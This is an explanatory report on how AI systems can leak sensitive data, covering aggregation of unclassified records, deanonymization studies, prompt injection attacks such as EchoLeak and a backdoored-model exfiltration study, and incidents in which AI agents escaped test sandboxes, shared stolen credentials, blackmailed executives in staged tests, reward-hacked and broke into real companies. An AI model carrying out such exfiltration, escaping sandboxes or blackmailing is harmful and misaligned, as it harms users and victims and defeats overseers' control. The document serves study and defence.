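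Refusing to answer suggests that there is something to hide. One alternative is a cover story, a false but plausible entry that the database shows to users without clearance. A ship on a secret mission might appear as "training". But *Inference and Cover Stories*, a US government paper, warned that one wrong detail could lead a user to doubt the rest of the record and look for the truth another way. Fuel orders and leave rosters could reveal that the ship isn't training, and an AI assistant can compare them with the listed mission in seconds.

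### An illustration: one site in 400

Imagine that an adversary knows that one of 400 military sites stores something sensitive, and has three unclassified facts about that site. It has its own electrical substation, like 1 in 10 of the sites. Its guards need a clearance, as they do at 1 in 5. It receives refrigerated deliveries, like 1 in 8. If each fact keeps exactly its share of the remaining candidates:

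400 × 1/10 = 40

40 × 1/5 = 8

8 × 1/8 = 1

We can express the same result in bits. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so an adversary needs log2(400), or about 8.6 bits, to pick one site out of 400. The three facts supply about 3.3, 2.3 and 3 bits, which add up to 8.6, though no single fact supplies even half of that total.

Facts that tend to occur together supply less information than independent ones. Sites with their own substation are probably large and important, so perhaps half of those 40 have cleared guards, which leaves 20. If a quarter of the 20 receive refrigerated deliveries, five remain. The adversary has gained 6.3 bits and needs another 2.3 to single out one site. If cleared guards were instead rare at sites with a substation, say 1 in 20, the second fact would narrow the 40 candidates to two.

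Wrong sites can also match all three facts by coincidence. If the facts are independent, each of the 399 wrong sites has a 1 in 400 chance of matching. On average about one will match, and the chance that none will is only about 37%, so a careful adversary would want a fourth fact.

Defenders can use this arithmetic too. Withholding the guards' clearance leaves five candidates, withholding the deliveries leaves eight, and withholding the substation leaves ten. An institution can therefore protect the site fairly well by withholding one record, preferably the one with the rarest fact, as long as somebody has noticed that the three can be combined.

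### What a language model changes

Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group for studying generative AI, made an early public statement of this worry about AI in February 2024. At a Pentagon conference, an audience member asked whether models might combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal classified information. Lugo had already answered that question about five times that day, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024).

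Lugo could not officially say that models piecing together secrets from unclassified data was a problem yet, but could "theorize pretty confidently" that it would be, because people were already doing this and models would do it faster and with far more information. Several minor operational details might together show where and when a unit would be, and maintenance manuals could also contribute. Lugo also doubted that anyone could trust a model's output to be real. The Foreign Policy In Focus opinion article *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* repeats the warning from Pentagon officials without these doubts. Lugo's prediction was reasonable, but Lugo did not claim to have tested it.

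The Defense Department already had software that inferred new facts from its data. A Canisius University blog post explains that people wrote the rules for those systems, and that the lists of rules were short enough to check for combinations that would produce classified results. Nobody can check a language model's weights this way.

Checking the documents instead is no easier. GAMECHANGER, the defence policy search engine, holds more than 50,000 documents, which make about 1.25 billion pairs and nearly 21 trillion groups of three. No review team could examine every combination in advance. A model can expose a secret without examining them all, because the user's question determines which documents the search program fetches, and the right question can bring up three that together reveal the secret.

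Older software needed a common field, such as a site number, to join two records. In ordinary files, a memo may call a building "Building 12", an invoice may give its street address, and a repair ticket may describe it as "the cold store behind the motor pool". A keyword search for one of these misses the other two, but a language model can often recognise that all three refer to the same place.

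People could always combine harmless records to uncover a secret, but the few analysts who were good at it usually had clearances and knew when to stop. A model does it for a supply clerk who asks an innocent question. If the clerk has permission to open each document, the request passes an ordinary access check. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this "aggregation inference" and argues that standard access controls don't settle whether a user may see the combined result. Tallam works for an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, but the payroll example shows that the gap exists.

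### How well do models link scattered records?

The closest public evidence is about identifying people rather than military sites. Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Both methods needed data in tables, so they didn't work on people whose details were scattered through ordinary text.

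*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that protection still holds. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew the right answers. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and wrongly identified 25. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

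In a second experiment, most of the improvement came from the reasoning step. The team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised each account, and a program converted the summaries into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are close together when the meanings are similar. Other models then reasoned about the 100 nearest candidates. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4%, and an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

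The researchers also found that people became easier to identify as more fragments were combined. They split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films each profile mentioned. At 90% accuracy, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

These results probably overstate how easily a model could find someone who is hiding, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. A smaller test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before release. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, although the team had to judge the matches by hand. A careful publisher's redaction therefore failed for about a quarter of the scientists, which matters to government offices because they also release documents with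 names blacked out.

Models can also build a detailed file on a person whose name is already known. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 consenting computer scientists, giving an agent only their names and employers. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. Human experts found about 15 in a similar time, all of them correct. Academics leave unusually full public records, and many of the facts may have needed no inference. Still, such a file would help an intruder decide which administrator to approach.

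Inside an institution, the fragments may belong to several agents, each with its own database. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios of this kind. In one, separate agents held customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. An attacker who questioned all of them could infer that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. The researchers compared several ways for the agents to decide whether to answer:

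| How the agents decided | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Reasoning about what the questioner might be trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Sharing their query histories, with any agent able to veto an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The attacker started with a correct plan for which agents to question, so a real attacker would probably do worse. Even the best compromise between stopping attackers and serving honest users left about a third of harmless tasks unfinished.

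Limiting what each agent may reveal is not enough to protect a secret. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that a chain of agents can leak much more than the limit on each one suggests. As an extreme example, suppose the secret is a yes or a no, and someone tosses a coin, with heads standing for yes. One agent knows only how the coin landed, and another knows only whether the result matches the secret. Neither agent can infer anything about the secret alone, but they can work it out by combining what they know.

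Evidence from business systems is thinner. Tallam cites an attack that split a legitimate request into individually harmless steps that together broke security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. But combining identifying details was only one of the attack's four methods, so the figure is weak evidence of how well aggregation works alone.

### Objections to mosaic reasoning

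Few people dispute that harmless records can reveal a secret when combined. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls this idea uncontroversial as a description of the world but objects to its use as an argument for withholding documents. Any document might complete some mosaic, so an agency can use the argument to withhold anything. Pozen considers the theory basically valid but complains that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove, and wants judges to examine such claims more closely.

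After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government closed certain deportation hearings to the public, partly because it argued that terrorists could piece together what they heard there. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected that argument because it could justify closing any hearing. Another appeals court accepted the closures later that year.

Lugo's doubt about whether the output is real also has force. A model can produce a fluent, detailed and false conclusion, and the risk grows when most of the records it examines contain no secret. Suppose a system correctly links half of the records that have a match, links 1% of them wrongly, and finds a false match for 1% of the records that have none. If every record has a match, 98% of its answers are right. If only 1 in 100 does, the share falls to a third:

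(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33

A system can compensate by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of the matches while being right 90% of the time. That estimate holds only if the method gives a false match for no more than about one in a million users who have no match, and they tested only about 5,000 such users. Even if none of those 5,000 had been falsely matched, the true error rate could still be 6 in 10,000, and at that rate nearly all of the method's answers would be wrong.

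An adversary can still use unreliable answers if they are easy to check. A foreign intelligence service that has narrowed 400 sites to five can point a satellite at each of the five. The institution is in a worse position because its security staff may have to treat every convincing answer, true or false, as a possible disclosure.

The adversary may also have the same records already. Arvin Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published as an article in 1992, argues that classification always has drawbacks, so officials should classify only what they can actually keep from an adversary. If all three facts about the sensitive site are on public websites, blocking the institution's own model mainly inconveniences its staff, because a foreign service can run its own model. The remedy is to stop publishing one of the facts, although copies may survive elsewhere. If one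 of the facts exists only in internal files, the institution's model could expose the secret, and restricting what it can combine does some good.

Even so, public data is more dangerous than it used to be. Lermen and colleagues argue that models mostly do what a skilled investigator could already do, but far more cheaply. A foreign intelligence service could always assign an analyst to one promising site. If investigating a site costs about as much as identifying a forum user, the service could now investigate all 400 sites for $1,600 or less.

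Cheap models could also make mosaic claims easier to test. Lermen and colleagues suggest using AI agents to try to identify people in a dataset before releasing it. Similarly, an agency that wants to withhold a document could give a model the public record with and without the document. It could then show a judge in private whether the model finds the secret only when the document is included. A negative result would not prove that release is safe, since a later model might find the secret. But the agency would have to say which secret it was worried about and how the document helps to reveal it. Judging by Pozen's critique, agencies have too rarely had to do this.

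## How can an outsider get data out through a trusted AI system?

An outsider normally needs an account on an institution's systems to read its files or combine them into something more sensitive. Once the institution connects an AI assistant to those files, the outsider may only need to get the assistant to read some text. For example, a supplier's invoice can contain instructions, and when an employee asks for a summary of it, the assistant may carry out those instructions with the employee's permissions.

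### Why planted instructions work

Well-written software keeps commands and data apart. It sends a database the command to store a customer's name and sends the name itself separately, so if a customer types a command into the name box, the database stores it as a name. If the software mixes the two, the database can run the customer's text as a command. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language many databases use. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because the two have the same underlying problem.

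Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands, but a language model reads the user's request and any outside text as a single stream. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority, but this is a learned tendency, not a rule that the computer enforces.

People often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in documents, so banning models from doing so would not solve the problem. An officer who asks an agent to deal with the requests in an inbox expects it to act on other people's emails. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who sent it and what the officer had in mind, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the text.

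Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. In prompt injection, the user is the victim and may never see the planted text. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of white text on a white background. Attackers can also put instructions in an image or a sound recording.

### The confused deputy and the three conditions for theft

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes, and one entered the name of the billing file. The compiler then overwrote the bills, which the user had no permission to change.

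*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as confused deputies whose problem differs slightly from the compiler's. The compiler did not keep track of whose permission applied to which file. An agent may act for one user throughout, but it cannot reliably work out what that user wanted, so it may follow instructions in a web page that it was only asked to summarise. Ordinary access checks miss the theft because the employee is allowed to open every file that the agent opens.

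Willison lists three conditions that together let an outsider steal data in this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a means of communicating with the outside. An assistant that reads an employee's files and incoming email and can open web pages meets all three. If it couldn't read private data, an outsider could plant instructions but would find nothing worth stealing. If it read only text that the employee wrote, the outsider would have no way to give it instructions. If it couldn't contact the outside, it might still collect a secret and show it to the employee, who was already allowed to see it, but the outsider would get nothing.

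Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, but an outsider could still use planted text to make the assistant delete files or give bad advice. Each condition is also part of why people want the assistant. Willison thinks the assistant's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. An isolated classified network already restricts it heavily, although data could still get out through a shared folder that an accomplice on the same network can open.

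An outsider may need to get very little data out to steal a secret. Microsoft points out that if an outsider can observe whether an agent uses a particular tool, each use or non-use can reveal one bit. A random twelve-character password drawn from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard contains 12 × log2(94), or about 79 bits, so 79 such signals would be enough to reveal it.

In July 2026, Willison described a similar leak from Anthropic's Claude. To prevent data theft, Anthropic had let Claude open only web addresses that came from the user, from a search or from a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter, and the order in which Claude opened the links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened.

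### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal an employee's data by sending one email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. Only employees could use Copilot, but it drew on their mailboxes to answer questions, and anyone could add text to those mailboxes by sending an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account of how Microsoft's defences failed one after another.

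Microsoft's first defence was a classifier, a program that checked incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers wrote their email as if to a human colleague and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through. Ravia says such emails are inherently hard to detect because many legitimate office messages also tell people what to do.

The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. The researchers had made it long and covered many common office topics so that the search program would fetch it. Copilot placed the email in the model's input next to internal documents, and the model followed the email's instruction to choose the most sensitive item in that input and write it into a web address.

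Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but the software recognised only some of the ways to write a link. The theft still depended on the employee clicking the link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image. Because browsers load images automatically, displaying the answer would send out a request containing the secret.

The last barrier was a list of approved websites from which Copilot's page could load images. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address, so the employee's browser contacted the attacker through Microsoft. In the email, the attacker had also asked the reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not name the email as a source.

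The EchoLeak attack was new because the victim did not have to click anything or point Copilot at the attacker's text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in real use. That claim is slightly overstated, since Willison lists data-theft flaws in commercial chatbots going back to April 2023, and nobody has found evidence that a criminal used EchoLeak.

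Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The company attempted a repair in April, found further problems in May and completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, thought five months was very long for such a repair and attributed part of the delay to finding the right Microsoft teams and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

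The repair closed one route, but researchers have found others. In May 2026, Willison described a newer Microsoft agent, Copilot Cowork, that could email its user without approval. Those emails could contain externally hosted images, which sent data out when the user opened the message. On 4 June, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a record of another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information.

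### Theft that does not show in the answer

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) argues that checking the answer made sense for chatbots, but that agents can also leak data through database queries, tool requests and stored memory. An institution that relies on employees to notice something wrong with an assistant's answers could therefore miss a leak. Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how much a person who saw only the answer would miss.

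The researchers built an agent around a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and put a made-up secret in its input. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. In the page's title, description, main text or link text, the researchers planted an instruction telling the agent to send the secret to their server. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

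Data reached the researchers' server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful thefts, the user saw a harmless answer with no sign of what had happened. In 120 runs with innocent pages, the agent never contacted the server.

Splitting the secret across requests can defeat software that looks for a complete password in each one, but it makes the theft less reliable. Data got out in 99% of runs when the secret was sent whole and 77% when it was split. The paper's figures on how well splitting hides a secret are less dependable. They show sensitive data as less likely to appear in the first three requests than in the first alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

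The team then tried several defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| A firm instruction to treat web content as data | 67% |
| Tags and instruction together | 57% |
| A list of approved web domains | 0% |

The difference between 67% and 57% is only three runs, so the tags may have added nothing. The approved list worked regardless of what the model did, because separate software checked each address before sending the request. But the researchers tested it with an address that was plainly not on the list.

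In practice, attackers look for an approved address they can send data through, as with EchoLeak. Willison describes two more cases. Salesforce's list of approved addresses for its AI agents still included an expired domain, so researchers registered it and collected the stolen data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, and researchers showed that planted instructions could make it upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

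Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the model's input and the agent had few protective instructions. They suspect that larger models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their tests can't show whether this is true, and some of the newest large models have done far better in other tests.

### A trigger hidden in the model

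An outsider can also plant the instruction in the model before an institution installs it. Zhang and Pei (2026) tested this in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* with an attack they named Back-Reveal. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and offers it online for download as a specialist assistant.

The researchers trained three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to behave normally unless a question contained certain words. In an assistant for people caring for Alzheimer's patients, the trigger might be the name of a common dementia drug. The assistant would then look up what it had stored about the user, such as a name and location, and send it to the attacker's server in a request disguised as a document search.

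The models started the theft in response to 94% to 99% of questions that contained the trigger. When the trigger had two or more words, they started it in response to at most 0.3% of general questions without the trigger. Their scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so an institution that checked only the quality of a model's answers would probably see nothing wrong.

The attacker's server could also reply in ways that drew out more information. For example, a remark that connection speeds vary by region could lead the model to ask where the user is, while an open request for the location would look suspicious. Zhang and Pei tested two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, against both kinds of reply. NeMo Guardrails removed 39% of the openly worded replies that reached it, but only 2% of the subtle ones. LLM Guard removed 59% and 8%.

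The researchers estimate that five rounds of conversation would yield about 7.8 of ten personal details. They calculated this from the success rates of the separate steps and assumed the user would keep answering, so they describe it as an upper bound.

Back-Reveal can start without any untrusted text in the agent's input, so screening emails and documents would not prevent the first theft. Restricting outbound network traffic still would. On an isolated network, the trigger could activate, but the request could not leave the network.

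### Attacking the platform: McKinsey's Lilli

Some attackers can ignore the model and exploit ordinary software flaws in an AI assistant's conversation database, document index or user account system.

On 28 February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall used an AI hacking agent to attack Lilli, a chatbot that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and within two hours could read and change the whole production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

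The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, addresses where other programs can send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one had a SQL injection flaw. CodeWall says the flaw gave access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey's consultants used the chatbot to discuss clients' finances, strategies and possible mergers.

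The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that determine how the chatbot answers. Someone able to edit them could have removed its safeguards or made it insert confidential information into answers, which consultants might then have copied into emails to clients. Such edits would have affected everyone who used Lilli, without the need to plant text in a document. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts.

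McKinsey (2026) replied that it had confirmed the flaw and fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm "identified no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. CodeWall's timeline supports the claim of a quick repair. CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March and confirmed that McKinsey closed all the open endpoints the next day.

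The two accounts are easier to reconcile if 46.5 million is the number of messages CodeWall could have accessed, rather than the number it read. It is possible to count the records in a database without retrieving their contents, and CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their scope. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, calls the flaw credible but says the evidence does not fully support the claimed scope.

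It is less clear whether the files were exposed. McKinsey said they were stored separately and never at risk, according to ig.technology, but CodeWall says the database contained direct download links for them. Both companies had a commercial reason to favor their own account, since CodeWall was looking for customers at the time and McKinsey had clients to reassure.

Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, told The Stack that these were classic web-security failures that happened to reach an AI system. That fairly describes the break-in. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, security researchers who studied an AI assistant after reading about the case, also argue that the worst flaws in such deployments are often unrelated to prompt injection.

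The AI system made the break-in more serious because staff explain to a chatbot what they are working on and why, and the platform stored those explanations in one place. Deleting old conversations would leave less to steal, but employees could no longer return to them.

### How well do filters and training hold up?

Companies commonly defend against prompt injection by using filters to detect planted instructions before the model reads them, and by training the model to ignore them. Microsoft classes filters as probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work but can't guarantee that it will fail. Training is also probabilistic. A deterministic defence, such as software that never loads outside images, works the same way whatever the model writes.

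Willison distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 50 emails would succeed at least once about 92% of the time:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A filter that catches one message will probably catch an identical copy, but an attacker can reword the message and can often test it on their own account before contacting the target.

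Attackers can also disguise malicious instructions. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) described a web page that made xAI's Grok leak users' chats and personal information. The page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. Researchers believe that filters missed the instructions because they inspected the text without decrypting it, while Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them. Grok was still leaking data two months after a researcher reported the problem. The report does not show that the version of Grok on GenAI.mil had the same flaw.

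The most encouraging result comes from a July 2026 test of Claude Code by Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired. The test used auto mode, which runs actions without asking the user to approve each one and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Willison reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

If those attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, the estimate should be based on the number of scenarios instead, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Testing a fixed set of scenarios also doesn't measure how well an attacker could do after studying the defence and adapting to it.

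Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package. An agent often has to install packages to do its job, so an instruction to install one more would look normal. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The two results are compatible because the tests used different tasks and attacks. Together they suggest that the best products now resist many known attacks but no leading model is immune.

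Researchers keep finding new attacks, and criminals are taking an interest. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July by exploiting the same weakness. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

Microsoft accepts that some attacks will get past its filters, and it advises other organisations to treat prompt injection as inevitable and limit the damage. Its own measures include blocking known ways of sending data out and letting administrators keep labelled files away from Copilot. Microsoft relies on the user's approval for some risky actions, such as sending an email Copilot has drafted.

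Another of Anthropic's tests casts doubt on user approval as a safeguard. The testers slipped one clearly dangerous command into the working sessions of 1,053 paid developers, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the low refusal rate is plausible because people who approve dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Approval probably works better when an agent rarely asks for it and the user can easily judge the action.

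OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, lets users limit the outgoing requests that ChatGPT can make. OpenAI states that planted instructions may still reach the model and distort its answers. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting was not for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but that it was worthwhile for people at higher risk, including those who work with sensitive data. Willison welcomed the setting but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief. A more selective defence would track where each piece of data came from and block only the requests that would carry protected data out.

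## Do models leak data or break into systems without being told to?

An agent can also disclose data or break into a system when no outsider has planted instructions. Researchers first showed this in 2025, using fictional companies. In 2026, agents did it on the real internet while AI developers and the British government were testing the agents' hacking skills.

### The 2025 leak test

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an office agent that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. The researchers gave it an ordinary business goal, then set up scenarios where misconduct looked like the only way to protect that goal or the model's position. The best known is the one in which models blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down.

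In another scenario, a model with a goal such as serving American interests learned from the company's email that management was taking the firm in a conflicting direction. The model could send military blueprints to a competitor that appeared to share its original goal, though nobody at the company had asked it to. Models leaked the blueprints in some runs even when nothing threatened to replace them, so the conflict over goals was enough to prompt a leak.

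The researchers then added rules to the models' instructions, including one against disclosing confidential information to unauthorised parties. The rules made misconduct less common but did not stop it, so a written rule, like a filter, cannot be relied on to work every time.

These models are now old, and training has improved. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. A good score on a well-known test may therefore mean only that the developer trained for it.

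### Objections to the staged tests

One objection to the 2025 study is that its scenarios were contrived. The inbox contained little except facts that gave the model a reason to leak, so it could probably tell which action the scenario was leading to. The model also had few options, whereas a human employee in the same situation could consult a lawyer, argue with management or resign.

Lynch and colleagues accepted much of this and knew of no similar case in real use. They replied that some models had written in their reasoning that the action was unethical before taking it, which is hard to explain as confusion. They also argued that models would behave better if they suspected a test, so the results might understate the problem. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where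 it wrote that it was in a test.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not control what the model concluded about its situation. Whatever led it to write "this is a test" may also have led it to behave well. In 2026, some models attacked real targets while stating that those targets were simulated. A model may therefore behave better if it suspects a test of its conduct, but worse if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise.

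### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. They had access to an internal library of software packages, which had flaws OpenAI did not know about, and they used those flaws to get online.

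According to OpenAI, the trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file that it could not reach. It left a note in the shared library in case an agent elsewhere had it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. The notes grew into an improvised message board, where agents exchanged credentials, commands and the results of their attempts to get further. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

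OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. A team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents overloaded the library. OpenAI took it offline, changed the access rules and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents rebuilt the board by writing messages as folder names.

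Every agent that could read the board had access to what the others posted. On 10 July, one agent found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them for the others. With such a board, an agent can start from the furthest point any other agent has reached instead of having to find its own way to gain access. The library was there only to supply software, so an institution that wants to keep its agents apart has to check every place where one agent can write something another can read.

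The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 parts of the production system that serves its datasets. They took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data into public datasets. One agent encrypted a private archive of test material, split it into five pieces and uploaded them to a public page.

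Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later published a study of the agents' collaboration. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the notes from May and June comes mostly from OpenAI.

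OpenAI blames the intrusion largely on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task in the intended way. During training, for example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

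Tasks that may have been impossible made matters worse. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 47

Agents worked for longer on hard tasks, which may partly explain why difficulty made them more likely to join the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join.

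### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests. It reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

In all four cases, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a fictional target. The prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

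| Model | What it touched | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described them as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk from a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
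| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped on realising that it was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this closely by September |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the victims had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. The lack of a reported intrusion is therefore poor evidence that no agent has been inside an institution's systems.

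In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still found no sign in these four cases that Claude had tried to hide its actions.

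Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems. CNN reported in August that Meta's model had hacked another company, and according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta's test had also been connected to the internet by accident. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during testing. The accounts of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did are much more detailed, so they are more useful for understanding causes.

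Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised the possibility that such disclosures are partly marketing, since they advertise how capable the models are. That motive may affect how a company describes an incident. But Anthropic also had to admit that its model had deleted a stranger's records, and a government institute that doesn't sell AI models soon reported worse behaviour from one of the same models.

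### The UK test

That institute, Britain's AISI, ran a challenge 122 times with seven models in July. The agents had tasks such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The only mistake in the set-up was in the task description, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution.

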